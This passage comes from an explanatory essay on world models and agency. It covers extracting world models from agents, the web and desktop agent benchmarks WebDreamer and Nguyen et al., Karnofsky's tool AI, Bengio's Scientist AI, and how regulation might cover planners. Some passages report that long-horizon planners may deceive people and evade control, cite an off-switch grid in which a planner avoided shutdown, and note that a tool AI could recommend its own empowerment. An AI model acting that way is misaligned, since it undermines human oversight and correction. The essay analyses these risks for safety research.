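Suppose a push moves a block over a line with probability 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the agent to make the push ten times, returning the block after each attempt. Before starting, the agent has to press a red or blue button. After pressing red, it succeeds if the block crosses the line at most $r$ times; after pressing blue, it succeeds if the block crosses more than $r$ times.

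| $r$ | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent presses blue up to $r=6$ and red from $r=7$. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the switch would come at $r=70$ and narrow the range to 0.694–0.704. The observer can infer these ranges from the agent's choice of button without watching any pushes.

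An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. At $P=0.7$, $n=100$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent ($\delta=0.9$) gives about the same bound if it can handle goals with 1,000 subgoals.

No procedure can recover the transition probabilities from the behaviour of a myopic agent, meaning one that is optimal only for goals its next action must achieve immediately. To choose between two pushes, such an agent has to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

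Richens and colleagues tested extracting a world model from agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents violated the theorem's assumption because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. The extracted model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) ext

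ends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose randomly. For agents that choose randomly, $\delta$ must be below one half, because an agent that picks the button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the probabilities are. It therefore achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the block.

The reverse of the theorem doesn't hold, because a table with every transition probability of the 20-state environment is a perfect world model but doesn't do anything. Adding search doesn't determine what the system will pursue, since PLDM used the same weights to approach a position and to move away from it. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, although some policies, such as DRC in Sokoban, do plan internally.

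Finding a world model in an AI system is only weak evidence that the system is an agent. Suppose 5% of AI systems were general agents, all with accurate world models, and half of the other systems had accurate world models too. Finding one in a system would raise the probability that the system is a general agent from 5% to only 9.5%. Agency is much stronger evidence of a world model. If a policy-trained agent handles many long tasks in some domain, its policy contains the information needed to simulate that domain, even if its developers never tried to train a world model.

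### Language and video models as world models

Language models are a good test of how much a world model adds, because researchers can run the same agent with and without simulated outcomes. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early system called RAP, in which a language model predicts the result of each candidate reasoning step, a reward function scores the partial solutions, and a tree search focuses on the most promising ones.

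WebDreamer applies the idea to websites:

1. GPT-4o proposes several actions, such as clicking a link, and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a world model describes in words how the page would change.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several ratings.
4. WebDreamer executes the action with the highest score and starts again from the new page.

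Simulation is useful here because some web actions, such as submitting an order, are hard to undo. Gu and colleagues compared several world models on three benchmarks. The table gives success rates:

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

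Dreamer-7B is the small Qwen model after further training on 3.1 million web interactions. A program clicked and typed on websites largely at random, and a larger model described what changed. This training involved no rewards, but it raised success by 4 to 5 percentage points on every benchmark. Better prediction can therefore make an agent more capable even if nobody changes its objective or search.

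WebDreamer did best when it looked only one step ahead. On VisualWebArena, a tree search that tried actions on the real pages and backtracked succeeded in 26.2% of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but took about four times as long.

WebDreamer uses a learned policy, GPT-4o, to propose actions. Gu and colleagues also describe GPT-4o's scoring as a value function. The agent without a world model achieved 70% to 81% of the success rate of WebDreamer with GPT-4o, so most of the competence came from the policy.

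Language models can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes WorldCoder, which models its environment as a Python program and then plans with that program. People can read such a program, unlike the weights of a neural network.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested what perfect predictions would add. Their agents operated desktop software in 360 tasks. At each step, a language model proposed three actions and then judged which was best, usually with a tutorial for the task. In one version, the researchers carried out each proposed action on a virtual machine and let the policy continue for up to three steps in all. They then showed the judge the real screenshots and reset the machine.

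| Version, with up to 50 steps per task | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| Policy with tutorial | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Policy and judge with tutorial | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| The same, with three predicted steps described in words | 52.3% | 71.4% |
| The same, with three real future steps | 58.0% | 72.3% |

Access to the real future added only 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in the failures, the judge often couldn't tell whether a future state showed progress or a finished task. Predictions did help the 32B model when it had no tutorial, so a world model may add more when the policy has less task knowledge. The design also limits the benefit of prediction, because the judge can choose only from actions the policy proposes.

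Even with perfect short-range prediction, an objective, a search and a loop, the better of the two agents failed more than a quarter of the tasks. This is strong evidence against the view that a good world model is nearly an agent.

It can also be hard to tell where a video model's competence comes from. Many video models have no input for a robot's actions, so engineers have to add one before a planner can use them. Cosmos has served as a planner's world model, though a very slow one. PILOT uses a video model only to draw subgoals, while *Cosmos Policy* turns one into a policy. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that video generators and "world-action models" have blurred the boundary between predicting the world and generating actions. A model that outputs actions as well as video already contains a policy, so its success doesn't show what prediction alone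 can do.

### Keeping prediction apart from agency

A third view is that developers can build powerful predictors that are not agents. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version of this in 2012. As *Tools versus agents* quotes him, a "tool AI" calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then explains the result to its user, while an agent does the same calculation and takes the action. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example of Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user.

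Scientist AI, a design that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves out more than the learned policy. It would only estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context.

| System | Action-dependent predictions | Objective | Search over actions | Loop that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | no | no | no | no |
| Scientist AI's predictor | yes | no | no | no |
| Karnofsky's tool AI | yes | yes | yes | no |
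| PETS | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design based on the principle that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". The training data would label most text as something somebody said. If a document claims that the Earth is flat, the system learns that its author made this claim and separately estimates whether it is true. The aim is for the system to learn about people's goals and deceptions without imitating them.

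A question-answering system could still influence the world through its answers. If training rewarded accuracy over the long run, for example, the system might learn to give answers that make people more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the effects of releasing a prediction never influence the training of the system that made it.

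PETS and PlaNet break this rule because the actions they choose determine the data they train on next. A model like DINO-WM, which learns from fixed recordings, can follow it as long as researchers don't select its settings by how well the planner performs.

The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\,R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss when predictors are initialized at random. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

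Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many questions, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound depends on them. The paper also leaves open how to build the system that labels the data.

The bound covers the predictor's own goals but not how people use it. The 2025 paper explains how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. This procedure adds an objective, a search for actions and a feedback loop to the predictor.

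In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio describes turning the predictor into a policy as a later stage of the research programme. He says "you can actually just produce a policy out of it" by asking which actions would achieve a goal safely. He recognizes that a smart enough policy could find actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. One of his remedies is to have the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions when that reliability is too low.

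In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement among the scorers underestimated the errors on the planner's own proposals, which gives some reason for caution. Scientist AI would estimate its uncertainty differently, but it would have the same problem if a search favoured actions whose risk it underestimates.

Gwern argues against tool AI that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. If a human has to approve every action, the system works more slowly and learns less from its own mistakes. How much the delay matters depends on the task. A robot that makes 20 decisions per second can't wait for approval. WebDreamer takes four or five actions per task, and each action takes 40 to 45 seconds, so a ten-second check of every action would make it only about a quarter slower.

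*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI might recommend being turned into an agent. If a user asks it for the best plan with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to let it act.

In 2012, Karnofsky thought tool AI "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI, according to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues were writing that the leading companies had turned to building agents. Developers may be able to keep goals out of a predictor, but whether it becomes part of an agent depends on who can access it and what they are allowed to connect it to.

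### What to watch besides prediction loss

Prediction loss is a poor guide to planning performance, so a forecaster needs other evidence. The most informative evidence comes from experiments that replace one part of an agent and leave the rest unchanged.

Replacing the world model with the real environment shows how much better predictions could help. This raised PlaNet's score on the finger task, so a better model could still have improved it. For the agents of Nguyen and colleagues, the gain was close to zero, so a forecaster shouldn't expect much from better world models until the judges improve. Replacing a learned scorer with the true reward shows how much the scorer limits the agent, and running the policy without a search shows how well it already performs on its own.

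A forecaster also benefits from knowing how quickly success falls as goals get farther away. If a new model improves only at 25 steps, it may just be better at short corrections. If success at 200 steps rises without subgoals or new demonstrations, the planner itself has become more competent. It is also useful to know whether a longer search improves the real outcome or only the predicted one. If only the predicted outcome improves, cheaper computing won't make the agent better.

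The forecaster should also track what the system has permission to do, how long it runs between human checks and how much each decision costs, since all three can change without new training. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that if language models become very good at planning before anyone builds capable agents, the first such agents could use all of that ability at once. The post discusses speeding up agent research so that capable agents arrive while this overhang is still small.

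WebDreamer is a small example of such a jump, since GPT-4o improved as a web agent by 5 to 11 percentage points without further training. The desktop experiments suggest that weak judges can prevent a model's latent capability from improving its performance.

### Whether rules about reinforcement learning would miss planners

A law that covered only policies trained with reinforcement learning would miss PETS, PlaNet and LeWorldModel. Lawmakers could avoid this by using "reinforcement learning" in its broad sense, but developers could then dispute whether the term covers a system that learned from recordings without rewards.

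In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that the incentive to deceive people and escape their control arises "not only for RL agents" but for long-term planning agents in general. Because tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, they propose barring developers from building such systems and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them.

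The grid with the off switch supports the focus on long-term planning, because the planner avoided the switch only when its horizon was long enough. Current planners like LeWorldModel's would probably fall outside the category, because they look only about 25 motor commands ahead and have few capabilities.

Regulators would still have to decide how to measure "long-term". The number of steps in the search is a bad measure, because a planner with a value function can look one step ahead and still pursue a distant goal, as in the door example. WebDreamer also simulates a single step but scores it by progress toward the whole task. A better test would be whether distant consequences affect the system's choices, however the system estimates those consequences.

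Thresholds for training compute can also miss planners. LeWorldModel trains on one GPU in a few hours, and a planner can do much of its computation after training, while it chooses actions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI agents, proposes rules based on the sequences of actions a system carries out autonomously. These rules would apply to both planners and policy-trained agents.

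They would also help assign responsibility. One company may train a world model, another may write the search, and a customer may supply the objective and connect the system to a robot. A rule that applies only to whoever trains the model could miss the customer, who adds the last parts that make the system an agent.
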